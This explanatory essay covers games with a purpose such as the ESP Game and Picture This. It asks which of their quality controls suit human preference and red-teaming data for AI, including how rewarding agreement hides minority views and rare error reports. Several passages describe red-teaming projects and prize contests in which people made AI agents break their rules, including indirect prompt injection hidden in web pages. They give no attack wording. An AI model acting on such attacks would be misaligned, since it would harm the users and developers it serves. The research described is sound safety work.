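# Games with a purpose as a source of red-teaming and preference data: which quality controls carry over

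## What games with a purpose are, and what data AI safety needs from people

A game with a purpose is designed so that people playing it for entertainment produce data or solve a computational problem by playing well. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, began this line of work in 2003 with the ESP Game, in which pairs of strangers attach words to pictures. In later games, players tagged music, supplied everyday facts or folded proteins. The people who run such games want accurate answers from anonymous strangers who mostly want points, and it is impractical to check every answer by hand. Over the years they settled on a handful of methods for keeping the data accurate.

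Developers of AI systems now need data from large numbers of people under much the same conditions. They collect judgements about which of two model answers is better, and they collect attacks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers could borrow the methods of the image-labelling games, but whether each method works for this data depends on what it assumes about the task. Those assumptions are easiest to see in the game that made the methods popular.

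### One round of the ESP Game

In 2003 computers could not reliably tell what a picture showed, so image search engines relied on the text around it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) reported that Google's first image result for "car" was a map of Chicago. People could label pictures accurately, but the work was tedious and therefore expensive.

The ESP Game turns image labeling into a guessing game. A server pairs each player at random with someone else online. The two players don't know who their partner is and can't send each other messages, but both see the same image. Each types words without seeing what the other types. Once both have typed the same word, the pair scores points and moves on to the next image. In the designers' example, one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", so "purse" becomes a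 label for the image. A pair has two and a half minutes and earns a large bonus for agreeing on 15 images. To skip a hard image, both players must press a pass button.

Players of the ESP Game learn only that they should "think like each other", which is why the game is named after extrasensory perception. The rules don't ask for a description, but two strangers who have only a picture in common will find it easiest to match by typing something the picture shows.

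To stop every pair from typing the same few obvious words, the game keeps a list of banned words for each image, which von Ahn and Dabbish called taboo words. An image starts with none. Once a pair agrees on a word, later pairs see it on the screen and can't type it, its singular or plural, or a phrase that contains it. The list shows up to six words, which pushes players from "man" towards something more specific. When pairs repeatedly pass on an image, the game retires it for some months.

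In the ESP Game's first four months, 13,630 people played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. To check the labels, von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 of the images, each with its first six labels, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these raters would have used about five of the six words to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and they judged fewer than 2% of the words unrelated to the picture. The test was small and used only images with more than five labels, which may have favoured pictures that are easy to describe. Still, the result was good enough that Google ran its own version, the Google Image Labeler, until 2011.

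### Three templates

The ESP Game's designers later sorted such games into three templates. The ESP Game is the standard example of one template, output agreement, in which both players see the same input and win by giving the same answer.

In an inversion-problem game, one player, the describer, sees an input, and the other has to guess it from the describer's hints. In Verbosity, for example, the describer might see the word "milk" and hint that it is white or that people eat cereal with it. If the guesser arrives at "milk", the game has collected some everyday facts about milk. A false hint makes the word harder to guess, so both players lose points.

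Edith Law and von Ahn developed input agreement after their first design for TagATune, a game for collecting tags for music and other sounds, failed. That design followed the ESP Game, with two people trying to type the same description of a 30-second clip. *Input-Agreement* (2009) reports that players often meant the same thing but typed different words, such as "cars on a street" and "traffic". The only strategies they found were to enter very general words like "music" or hope for a lucky match, and 36% of the time they passed without entering a description. In the released version, each player hears a clip that may or may not be the same as the partner's. The two can read each other's tags, and each must decide whether they are hearing the same thing. Both score only if both decide correctly, which gives each player a reason to describe their own clip well. Players passed on only 0.5%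 of some 440,000 rounds. But because they could read each other's tags, they also used them to send messages that did not describe the sound, typing "same" 12,610 times and "diff" 11,046 times.

A rule that worked on pictures failed on sounds because two honest people rarely describe a sound in the same words. The data that AI developers need differs from pictures much more than sounds do.

### Preference data and the reward model

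Preference data records which of two or more model answers to a prompt a person judged better. Some interfaces offer a scale, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected answer before training. Comparing answers suits qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

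From these records developers train a reward model, a model that scores answers. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer, which takes a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. The training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer the score c and the rejected answer the score r. The probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is then taken to be

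1 / (1 + e^(r − c)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for the chosen answer gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of log(1 + e^(r − c)) over all pairs. The penalty for a pair is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

That asymmetry matters for data quality. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer in a pair two points higher. An honest vote agrees with those scores, so it barely changes them. A careless vote for the worse answer pushes them about seven times as hard in the wrong direction, though enough honest votes on similar pairs can outweigh it.

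Once the reward model is ready, the developer's main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two steps and warns that good preference data is costly and slow to gather at scale. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, against less than a cent for one made by a model, but he expects large projects to keep using people. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while model judgements are consistent but have systematic errors. People do tend to favour long answers and flattery, and Lambert notes that these biases can pass into the finished model.

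Lambert also notes that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The formula likewise depends only on the difference between the two scores. Organisers trying to catch careless players therefore often have no correct answer to check them against.

### Red-teaming data

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the failures. A typical red-teaming record contains the attack (which may be one message or a long conversation), the system's response, and a verdict on whether the attack succeeded. The verdict may come from a program, a model or a person.

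Much red-teaming is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. These are counts of publications, not of the failures each approach finds. Participants in the manual exercises ranged from crowdworkers with no stated expertise to licensed professionals, and their incentives ranged from a fixed fee or prize money to a sense of contributing to AI safety.

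Red-teaming data can be used to test and train AI models. Attacks that worked against one model can be used to test the next. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic that also used the data for training. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to catch a failure, and it produced preference data in which the chosen reply was the worse one. Anthropic trained a reward model for harmlessness on such pairs. The researchers then used the reward model in reinforcement learning, and also as a filter to select the two least harmful of 16 candidate replies. The filtered models were the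 hardest to attack, though partly because they gave evasive answers.

Ganguli and colleagues let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. When other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, they often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. The judgment of whether an attack succeeded can therefore lack a settled right answer, as preference judgments do.

### Four ways of collecting the data

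Evidence on quality controls comes from four kinds of data collection, which people take part in for different reasons. In a game played for fun, enjoyment is the only reward. Players who get bored or frustrated leave, so a control that spoils the game also loses the data they would have provided.

Contests with prizes pay people for results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large one, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform from the company Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. People who could make AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, break their rules in 44 simulated settings shared $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. AI judges gave quick verdicts, which human experts could review on appeal. The organisers then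 chose 4,700 attacks as a test set and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a newer contest on the same platform, which tested attacks hidden in material that an agent processes, such as a web page. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers had 8,648 successful attacks from 464 participants.

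Paid labellers work by the piece or by the hour. Ganguli and colleagues paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and $20 an hour on the freelance site Upwork. Companies that buy preference data at larger scale tend to use specialised vendors. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks.

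Voting platforms usually don't pay voters. The best-known one is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which has no connection with Gray Swan's contests. Visitors chat with AI models for free, compare answers and vote, and the votes shape a public leaderboard. An individual voter gains nothing by voting one way or the other, but the companies whose models are on the leaderboard may gain a good deal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

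The boundaries between types of contributor are loose. Many of the paid workers in Anthropic's project enjoyed the task and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful. For quality control, all these contributors count as players, because each faces rules, some kind of reward and a choice about how much care to take.

### The standard controls, and three questions to ask of them

Five controls recur in the games of the 2000s:

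- Rewarding agreement: two players score when they give the same answer to the same input.
- Random pairing: the game chooses partners by chance, so that friends cannot plan their answers together.
- Test items: the organiser mixes in inputs with known answers and distrusts players who get them wrong.
- Repetition: the organiser accepts an answer only after several players have given it independently.
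- Off-limits answers: players may not give an answer that the game has already collected.

Each control takes something about the task for granted, and three questions help to find out what.

A match between two players is evidence about a picture only if each of them chose the word independently. The ESP Game ensures this by keeping partners anonymous and preventing them from communicating. AI safety data may lack this independence, because people who attack AI systems may well learn from one another's successes, and people who compare the systems' answers may all be misled by the same confident tone.

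Image labels, preferences and attacks differ in how far they can be checked. Anyone who doubts the label "purse" can look at the picture. If someone prefers one of two decent answers, there is no similar fact to check that preference against. Anyone can rerun an attack with the same input and see what the model does, but someone still has to decide whether the response counts as a failure.

Games also differ in whether the score rewards the answer that the organiser wants. The ESP Game gives players points for matching each other's answers, while the organiser wants descriptions of the picture. Players produce those descriptions as long as describing the picture is the easiest way to match. In a red-teaming contest that rewards every success, a player may do best by repeating one trick with small changes, although the developer would learn more from a single failure that nobody had seen before.

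## What rewarding agreement actually measures

When two players of the ESP Game type the same word, nobody checks the word against the picture. The organiser trusts the match because of von Ahn and Dabbish's argument that strangers who share only an image will match most easily by describing it.

Von Ahn and Dabbish's data fit the argument. Besides collecting the ratings described earlier, they picked ten of the game's labels at random, looked at the images that carried each one, and found that every image suited its label. They also asked 15 people to describe 20 images in six words each. For every image, the three most common words were among the game's labels. Both checks test whether the labels are true of the pictures, so a game that produced only true but obvious words would also have passed.

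Even when players are honest strangers, their agreement can be weak evidence that a label describes the picture well. They have more in common than the picture, and a careful description is often a poor way to match a partner's answer.

### What partners share besides the picture

Partners in the ESP Game also see the same list of off-limits words. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, tested how far a player could get with that list alone by writing a program that played Google's version of the game without analysing the image. The program used a collection of images that people had already labelled to estimate how often each word appeared as a label and how often the words now off limits had come before it. It combined these estimates into a probability for each word and typed the most likely words first. When "car" and "suv" were off limits, for example, it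 tried "wheels" and "vehicle" and then typed "truck", which matched. The researchers slowed the program to a human pace of one word every 4.4 seconds.

In 205 test games covering 1,335 images, the program matched its human partner on 69% of the images. On the 1,105 images that had at least one off-limits word, it matched on 81%. These figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the other 230 images, where it could use only the general popularity of words. Matches typically came on the partner's second word, so the program did not depend on partners typing long lists of guesses.

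A match is therefore weak evidence that both players looked at the picture. In these games the human partner did look, which kept the labels tied to the image. Two copies of the program would have matched every time, on words that neither had checked against the image. Robertson and colleagues thought that many of the game's labels added little, though they did not think the labels were wrong. For example, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man", and 68% of those labelled "clouds" were also labelled "sky".

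The program could use only the list of off-limits words, but people can also look at the picture. *Don't Look Here* (Bodoff and Vaknin, 2013) examined whether the list influences people too. Forty volunteers played one of two versions of the game. In one version they saw the off-limits words from the start, and in the other they learned that a word was off limits only when they typed it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in meaning between the players' words and the off-limits words was 0.21 when the list was visible and 0.18 when it was hidden. The labels collected for each picture were also more alike when players could see the list (0.24 against 0.17).

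These differences are small, and the first comparison makes its result look more certain than it is by treating one player's answers to different pictures as independent. Bodoff and Vaknin suggest that seeing a word may bring related words to mind, or that players may deliberately use the list as a hint about what a partner will type. If either explanation is right, some of the agreement comes from the list and not from the picture.

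### Why obvious words win

Even if partners shared nothing but the image, they would still have to choose among many true descriptions of it. Jain and Parkes (2013) modelled that choice in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*. Each picture has a stock of relevant words, some more common than others. A player first chooses how much effort to make. With low effort, she thinks only of the more common words. With high effort, she thinks of the same number of words but draws them from the whole stock. She then decides in what order to type them. Because the game is timed and gives the same reward for every match, Jain and Parkes assume that players want to match as early as possible and don't care on which word.

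Under these assumptions, it is an equilibrium for both players to make a low effort and type their most common words first, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. The result holds for any word frequencies, unless all words are equally common. The model has no penalty for effort, so players avoid rare words only because a partner is unlikely to think of them.

*The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems* (Jain and Parkes, 2009) uses the example of a picture of a red Ferrari. To simplify their model, suppose each player thinks of just one word. With high effort, the word is "red" with a probability of 50%, "car" with 30% and "Ferrari" with 20%. With low effort, it is "red" with a probability of 62.5%, "car" with 37.5% and never "Ferrari". The last column of the table uses a different scoring rule, in which a match earns one point for "red", two for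 "car" and three for "Ferrari".

| Player's effort | Partner's effort | Chance of a match | Average points if rarer words pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 53.1% | 0.67 |
| High | Low | 42.5% | 0.54 |
| Low | High | 42.5% | 0.54 |
| High | High | 38.0% | 0.55 |

If every matching answer earns the same number of points, a player does better with low effort whatever the partner does. If a player makes an effort for the organiser's sake, both players lose points.

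Jain and Parkes then suppose that players would rather match on a rare word than a common one and no longer care how long it takes. Under these preferences, typing common words first never helps a player and sometimes hurts. Typing rare words first becomes an equilibrium between players who make the same effort. High effort can also be part of an equilibrium if points rise steeply enough with rarity. For word frequencies like those of English, it is enough for each word to earn a fixed number of points more than the next more common word.

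Low effort, however, remains an equilibrium under the new preferences, with players typing the rarest of their common words first. In the Ferrari example, high effort and low effort are both equilibria. High effort earns slightly more than low effort when the partner also makes a high effort (0.55 points against 0.54), but clearly less when the partner makes a low effort (0.54 against 0.67). Better scoring makes careful play possible but doesn't ensure it, because players who have settled on easy words have no reason to change unless their partners change too.

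The organiser also has to know which words are relevant to a picture before assigning them points, although the game is meant to find that out. Jain and Parkes suggest adding points later, once more pairs have played the image. They describe off-limits words as a crude form of the same incentive, since a match on a banned word earns nothing and all other matches earn the same. Google varied its scores from 50 to 150 points a match, but Robertson and colleagues found that this hardly changed the best way to play. Their program chose the same first word in 95% of cases whether it was playing for points or for matches. They proposed awarding points according to how surprising a label is, which matters more for collecting varied attacks.

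Human players seem to type obvious words first. Robertson and colleagues used their program to estimate how predictable each successive word from a human player was. A typical first word had a probability of about 1 in 400, and a typical fifth or later word about 1 in 3,300. Jain and Parkes predict this order, though people may follow it without any strategy, because common words come to mind first. Either way, the organiser loses the more informative words because the round ends at the first match.

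In Jain and Parkes's model, players choose only from words that are relevant to the picture. They may call a Victorian house a "building", but never a boat. The model therefore explains why labels are vague, but it doesn't show whether rewarding agreement could also make them false.

### Agreement and common knowledge

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied agreement in a more general form that also covers questions with right and wrong answers. Two players receive the same question, answer separately and earn more the closer their answers are. Closeness might mean a match for labels, while for two transcripts of the same recording it might be measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

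Rewarding players for agreeing provably elicits common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose two players see a photograph of a dachshund, and one recognises the breed while the other can tell only that it is a dog. Only "dog" is then common knowledge between them.

According to the theorem, every question has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that would be correct for someone who knew only what is common knowledge between them. Common knowledge is by definition the same for both players, so their answers coincide and both earn the maximum. A player who gave any other answer would earn less. This argument does not work for private knowledge, because the partner may not have it.

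A label can be specific and still be common knowledge. One of the ten labels that von Ahn and Dabbish drew at random was "Witherspoon", for the actress Reese Witherspoon. A player who recognised her in 2003 could reasonably expect a stranger to recognise her too. A player who recognises a woodcock can't expect the same, and does better to type "bird".

Sometimes, though, the players' common knowledge is much less than what either one knows. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three possible situations, here called A, B and C. Each player names a shape and earns a point if their answers match.

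| Situation | Probability | Right answer | What player 1 can tell | What player 2 can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Star | It is A | It is A or B |
| B | 35% | Triangle | It is B or C | It is A or B |
| C | 25% | Triangle | It is B or C | It is C |

Player 1 always knows the right answer, but the players have no common knowledge beyond the probabilities they started with. In situation A, player 1 knows that it is A, but player 2 thinks it might be B, and in B player 1 would think it might be C. Neither can count on the other to have ruled anything out. Based on the starting probabilities alone, "triangle" is the better answer, with a 60% chance of being right. In the equilibrium that the theorem describes, both players therefore answer "triangle" every time, so they always agree but are wrong in 40% of cases.

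The players may not even reach that equilibrium. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to answer honestly. When player 2 cannot tell A from B, the honest answer is "star", because A is slightly more likely. In situation B or C, player 1 knows that the answer is "triangle", but there is a 58% chance that the situation is B and player 2 will answer "star", so she answers "star" too. She now answers "star" in every situation, so player 2's best reply is to do the same. As a result, both players answer "star" in situation C even though they both know that the right answer is "triangle".

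Waggoner and Chen show that this can happen even when the right answer is almost certain from the start. It need not happen when the question asks for an average, such as an estimate of the number of cells in a microscope image. If the penalty is the square of the distance between the two answers, the same kind of reasoning leads players to the common-knowledge answer. When players have to pick the most likely option, as a reviewer does when marking an AI model's answer as safe or unsafe, no way of rewarding agreement guarantees that they reach the common-knowledge answer in every case.

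A better payment rule cannot fully solve the problem. Waggoner and Chen prove that if the organiser neither checks answers nor assumes anything about what players know, no rule can guarantee an equilibrium in which players do strictly best by revealing more than common knowledge. For example, one expert might be playing with people who know nothing about the question and who answer the same way whatever the truth is. Her payment depends only on the answers, so the answer that pays her best is also the same whatever the truth is. A fixed fee would remove her reason to lie, but she would then earn nothing extra for working out the answer. Peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that use other people's reports in more elaborate ways, gets past this limit by making assumptions about what players know.

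Waggoner and Chen also show that, under very weak conditions, every such rule has equilibria in which the answers carry no information. For example, if all ESP players typed "a" for every image, nobody could gain by typing anything else.

They nevertheless defend rewarding agreement. An organiser can use it without knowing anything about what the players know. It is easy to explain and run, and it works for any kind of answer, while many alternatives work only when there are two possible answers. Its guarantee is modest but holds for every pair of players, which no rule that draws out private knowledge can offer.

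How useful the guarantee is depends on what the data is for. People searching for pictures mostly use words that other people know, so common knowledge suits image search fairly well. But Robertson and colleagues noted that Microsoft's image search already returned 150 million results for "car", so one more image with that label was of little use.

### An error that only one reviewer notices

A developer who asks people to check a model's answers learns the most from reports of errors that few people notice, and little from errors that everyone can see. Rewarding people for agreeing with each other discourages the more useful reports.

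Suppose two reviewers each mark an answer as "fine" or "flawed" and earn a point if they agree. The question was about medicine for a child, but the model gave the adult dose. One reviewer notices the error and thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner has noticed it too. If her partner reports honestly, she has a 30% chance of earning the point by marking "flawed" and a 70% chance by marking "fine", so she has an incentive to mark "fine". Other reviewers who notice the error face the same odds. Once they also start to mark such answers as "fine", the chance of matching on "flawed" falls from 30% towards zero.

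When a game rewards agreement, a player with an honest partner gains by reporting an error only if the partner is more likely than not to have noticed it too. Other errors can go unreported even if nobody colludes or is careless. The same incentive discourages minority opinions on questions of taste.

Withholding private knowledge is worse for safety labels than for image labels, because it makes them wrong rather than just vaguer. A player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" has still given a true label. A reviewer who must choose between "flawed" and "fine" gives a false one if she notices a flaw and doesn't report it. The organiser may not notice the problem, because reviewers agree more often once they stop reporting subtle errors, and anyone measuring quality by the rate of agreement would see it improve.

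Real reviewers will not all behave like this. Many would report the wrong dose because it matters, even if they lost points, and few people work out probabilities in the middle of a game. The theory shows which way the reward pushes them. The push is probably strongest on frequent players, who have the most chances to learn which answers earn points.

Reviewers can also agree on a mistake without any strategy. If a confident answer misleads both of them, each earns a point for marking it "fine".

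Organisers can make agreement more informative by changing who plays with whom. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested "theme rooms" for players with a particular interest, so that people who know about art, for example, might label a painting with its title and the artist's name. Pairing people with the same expertise gives them more common knowledge. If two children's nurses each knew the other's job, both could expect their partner to notice a wrong dose, and "flawed" would become the answer more likely to match. But the organiser has to know beforehand which specialists an answer calls for, which is hard for failures nobody has thought of yet.

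## Agreement games for preferences, and the loss of minority views

Rewarding agreement gives players with less common tastes a reason to hide them, just as it discourages players from reporting errors that few people notice. Even so, designers in the late 2000s collected preferences this way, and it worked well for their purpose.

### Matchin and Picture This

In Matchin, a game by Severin Hacker and von Ahn, two players see the same pair of images. Each clicks on the one they think their partner would prefer, and they score if their choices match. Carnegie Mellon University announced the game in 2008 as a way to help search engines rank images. Tens of thousands of people played, making millions of choices.

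Matchin asks players to predict which of two images their partner will choose, so a player who likes one image but expects her partner to choose the other answers truthfully by clicking on the other. The game therefore records what people think others like. Players' own tastes still influenced their choices to some extent, since Hacker and von Ahn could predict a player's gender from choices on a specially selected set of images. If all players had predicted an average stranger's choices in the same way, men's and women's choices would not have differed.

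Microsoft's Picture This asked players for their own opinion but rewarded them in the same way. Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009), in *Learning Consensus Opinion*, describe the rules. The game paired each player with a random partner, or with a program if nobody was free within a few seconds. A round had four steps:

1. Both players saw a search query, such as "microphone", and the same set of images, three in the first round. The game shuffled the images separately for each player.
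2. Each player picked the image that best matched the query.
3. If they picked the same image, each earned as many points as there were images on the screen, and the next round had one image more, up to nine.
4. If they picked different images, they earned nothing, and the next round had one image fewer, down to two.

The game ended after two minutes or when the pair reached 100 points. Players who had signed in could exchange points for T-shirts, music or computer hardware.

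Because of the shuffling, two players who always clicked on the first image matched no more often than chance. *Tacit Understanding Game (TUG)* (2025) describes a game in which two players pick words that go with a keyword. The game also shuffles the words for each player. In Picture This, players could also choose "no good image". If both did, the next round had one more image but they earned no points, so a pair could not win by rejecting everything.

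In 34 days, players completed about 2.3 million rounds with a human partner, on 427 queries. Bennett and his co-authors split each choice into pairs, so a player who picked one image out of five expressed four preferences, one over each of the other images. This produced about 18 million pairwise preferences.

They tried three ways of turning these preferences into a ranking for each query. The simplest scored an image by how often it won when it appeared. Another used the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers now use for reward models. A third, borrowed from a program that predicts moves in the board game Go, kept a running estimate of each image's score and its uncertainty. All three treated "no good image" as a vote for an imaginary neutral image over every picture on the screen.

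To test the rankings, Bennett and colleagues divided the players between two servers, learned the scores from one group and predicted the choices of the other. The two more elaborate methods made about a third as many errors as the ranking of Microsoft's own search engine. The researchers also trained each method once on only the choices where partners had agreed, and once on all human choices. Every method did better when trained on all the choices. The full set was more than twice as large and included some choices made with a program as partner, so part of the gain may come from volume. But if the choices that failed to match had been random clicks, adding them would not have helped.

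Bennett and colleagues nevertheless tested their predictions only on choices where two partners agreed, because they took agreement as a sign that a choice was trustworthy. This suited their aim of producing a consensus ranking of search results, but the test could not show how well the predictions reflected less common preferences.

### How a 70/30 split becomes unanimous

Suppose a game shows two players the same two AI answers, A and B, and gives each player one point if they choose the same one. One player prefers A but expects 70% of possible partners to choose B. By her estimate, she would score 0.7 points on average by choosing B and 0.3 by choosing A, so she does better by reporting a preference she doesn't have.

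A player does best by answering honestly only if her favourite is the option she expects the most other players to choose. With two options, that means more than half of them, but with more options it could be as few as 30% if every other option gets a smaller share.

Suppose that 70 of 100 players prefer B, 30 prefer A, and all of them know this. Every player then earns most by voting for B, including the 30 who prefer A. The organiser receives 100 votes for B and cannot tell whether 51, 70 or all 100 players prefer it. Even when 60 players prefer A, B gets all 100 votes if everyone believes that most players prefer B. Mistaken beliefs can also preserve minority views, since a player who wrongly assumes that others share her taste will vote honestly.

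The minority's share of the votes also shrinks when everyone is honest, if the organiser keeps only the choices on which partners agreed. If 70% of players prefer B, 30% prefer A, and pairing is random, both partners choose B 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), both choose A 9% of the time, and they differ in the remaining 42%. Among the pairs that match, 84% chose B.

The table shows what a reward model would learn from each set of votes. The last column gives the difference between the scores of B and A that best fits the votes under the Bradley–Terry formula.

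| How players vote and what the organiser keeps | Votes for B | Votes for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes, all kept | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Honest votes, only matching pairs kept | 84% | 16% | 1.69 |
| Everyone votes for the expected favourite | 100% | 0% | No upper limit |

Whatever the split, keeping only matching pairs squares the odds in favour of B, which exactly doubles the difference in scores. The order of the answers stays the same, so this does little harm to a search engine that only needs to put the best pictures first, but it does more harm when a developer trains a model on the scores, because larger differences push the model harder towards the majority's answer. When the votes are unanimous, moving the two scores further apart always improves the fit, so training keeps doing so until some other part of the procedure stops it.

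### Why matching on two options is weak evidence

Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers match half the time. Honest players whose preferences split 70/30 match 58% of the time, so the agreement rate barely separates them from coin-tossers. Players who all vote for the expected favourite match every time.

Picture This did better because it usually offered more choices. Partners agreed in about half the rounds, compared with the 28% that Bennett and colleagues calculated for random clicking, even though the game often selected images of similar quality to make the choice harder. With nine images, two random clicks match one time in nine. With only two answers, players choosing at random would match three times in a row about as often. But comparing nine pictures takes a few seconds, while comparing nine long answers from an AI model might take half an hour. Bennett and colleagues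 doubted that a fast game would suit web pages, which take longer to judge than images.

*Thumbs-Up* (Dasdan, Drome and Kolay, 2009) had players at Yahoo choose which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. In one week, 52 of the company's engineers played 1,223 games, and almost all of them reached agreement in "more than half" of their games. Random choices would have produced agreement in about half. A ranking built from the players' choices alone came within 1% of a major search engine's on a standard measure of relevance. A version that beat the search engine by up to 8% also used grades from professional judges, so its success is weaker evidence of the value of the players' choices.

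The rules of the ESP Game don't work when only two answers are possible. In *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, Yu and Yan considered photographs that show either a cat or a dog. One player could type both "cat" and "dog" and match whatever the partner typed. Once players had agreed on the right label, making it off-limits would leave later players with only the wrong one. Yu and Yan therefore allowed each player a single guess and had two pairs compete. The first pair to disagree lost the round.

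Penalising disagreement discourages guessing. If a match earns a point and a mismatch loses one, players who guess at random average zero. But the penalty also gives the player who prefers A more reason to vote against her preference. She now loses 0.4 points on average by choosing A and gains 0.4 by choosing B, a difference of 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 without the penalty. The penalty does no harm in the cats-and-dogs task, where the minority is wrong.

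Chance agreement can also be far higher than half. If reviewers mark 95% of answers as safe, two of them who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree about 90% of the time. A measure called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives an example in which four AI judges rated the faithfulness of 1,139 answers to legal questions. They agreed 84.3% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 74.7%, so kappa was only 0.38. Kappa shows when agreement is no better than random labeling would produce, but it can't detect players who study the answers and then vote for whatever they expect others to choose, because their votes match more often than chance predicts.

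### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Whether an organiser should want players to agree depends on the players' role. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for people who judge AI answers. They may stand in for the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public and have their own say in how the system behaves.

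Coyne argues that checking whether people agree makes sense when they are standing in for the designers or reporting facts, because there is a single standard for them to converge on. For example, if a company's policy forbids its model to reveal private home addresses, a reviewer who passes an answer containing one has made a mistake, and outvoting her improves the data. When people instead represent the range of views in a population, Coyne sees no reason to expect much agreement and considers such checks inappropriate.

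Adding votes removes errors when reviewers judge whether an answer breaks a rule, but it hides disagreement when they say which answer they prefer. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether an answer breaks a rule, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78% of the time, and with enough reviewers it is almost always right. Now suppose that 70% of people prefer answer B. A majority of three people picked at random will favour B 78% of the time, and a majority of a large group will almost always do so, even though 30% of people do not prefer B.

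The wording of the question helps to settle which case applies. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A player who answers the second question with a view she doesn't share isn't hiding her own opinion, since the question is about other people. As in Matchin, rewarding agreement then rewards players for doing the task they were set. The result is still only a judgment of what most people think, and doesn't show how large the majority is.

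Many safety judgements fall between a settled rule and a matter of taste. For this reason *DICES*, a 2023 dataset of safety judgements, keeps each person's ratings. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the line between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people judged each post. Its results suggest that models trained on the majority label become overconfident specifically on posts where people disagree. The paper suggests that reward models may have the same problem, but it tested only one kind of model on one dataset.

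A 2–1 vote among three raters is also hard to interpret. One rater may have a different idea of what counts as hateful, or may have misread the post. If everyone would agree after careful reading but each rater independently gets one in ten yes-or-no judgements wrong, 27% of posts will still end in a 2–1 vote. With a hundred such raters, a 70/30 split would almost never arise by accident. Larger groups of raters, like those in DICES, can therefore show real division.

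The same difficulty affects *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of preferences in Malaysia in which 20 people marked AI answers as acceptable or not. Each of 107 prompts had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. The researchers illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the present country with Sabah and Sarawak. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority support, so choosing a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

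That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended the discarded answers from a coherent local or practical point of view. The study also points to a problem unrelated to minority views. In a forced choice, someone who finds both answers good still has to reject one.

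Some disagreement comes from people who have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a person who rates the same correct explanation at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Asking the same people twice would help separate such cases from real differences. If 30 of 100 people choose A and the same 30 choose it again a month later, they have a minority taste. If a different 30 choose it the second time, most of the 100 were probably indifferent.

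Few preference datasets include enough repeated questions for that, so developers have to guess. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular cultural groups and gives less weight to a group's vote the more sharply it contradicts a reward model for the whole population. It assumes that real cultural differences tend to be subtle, and that a vote that strongly contradicts everyone else is more likely to be a mistake. The method removes noise if that assumption holds. Otherwise, it discounts a group's views most heavily on the questions where the group differs most from everyone else, and it would also discount the one reviewer who noticed the wrong dose.

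### Training on divided votes

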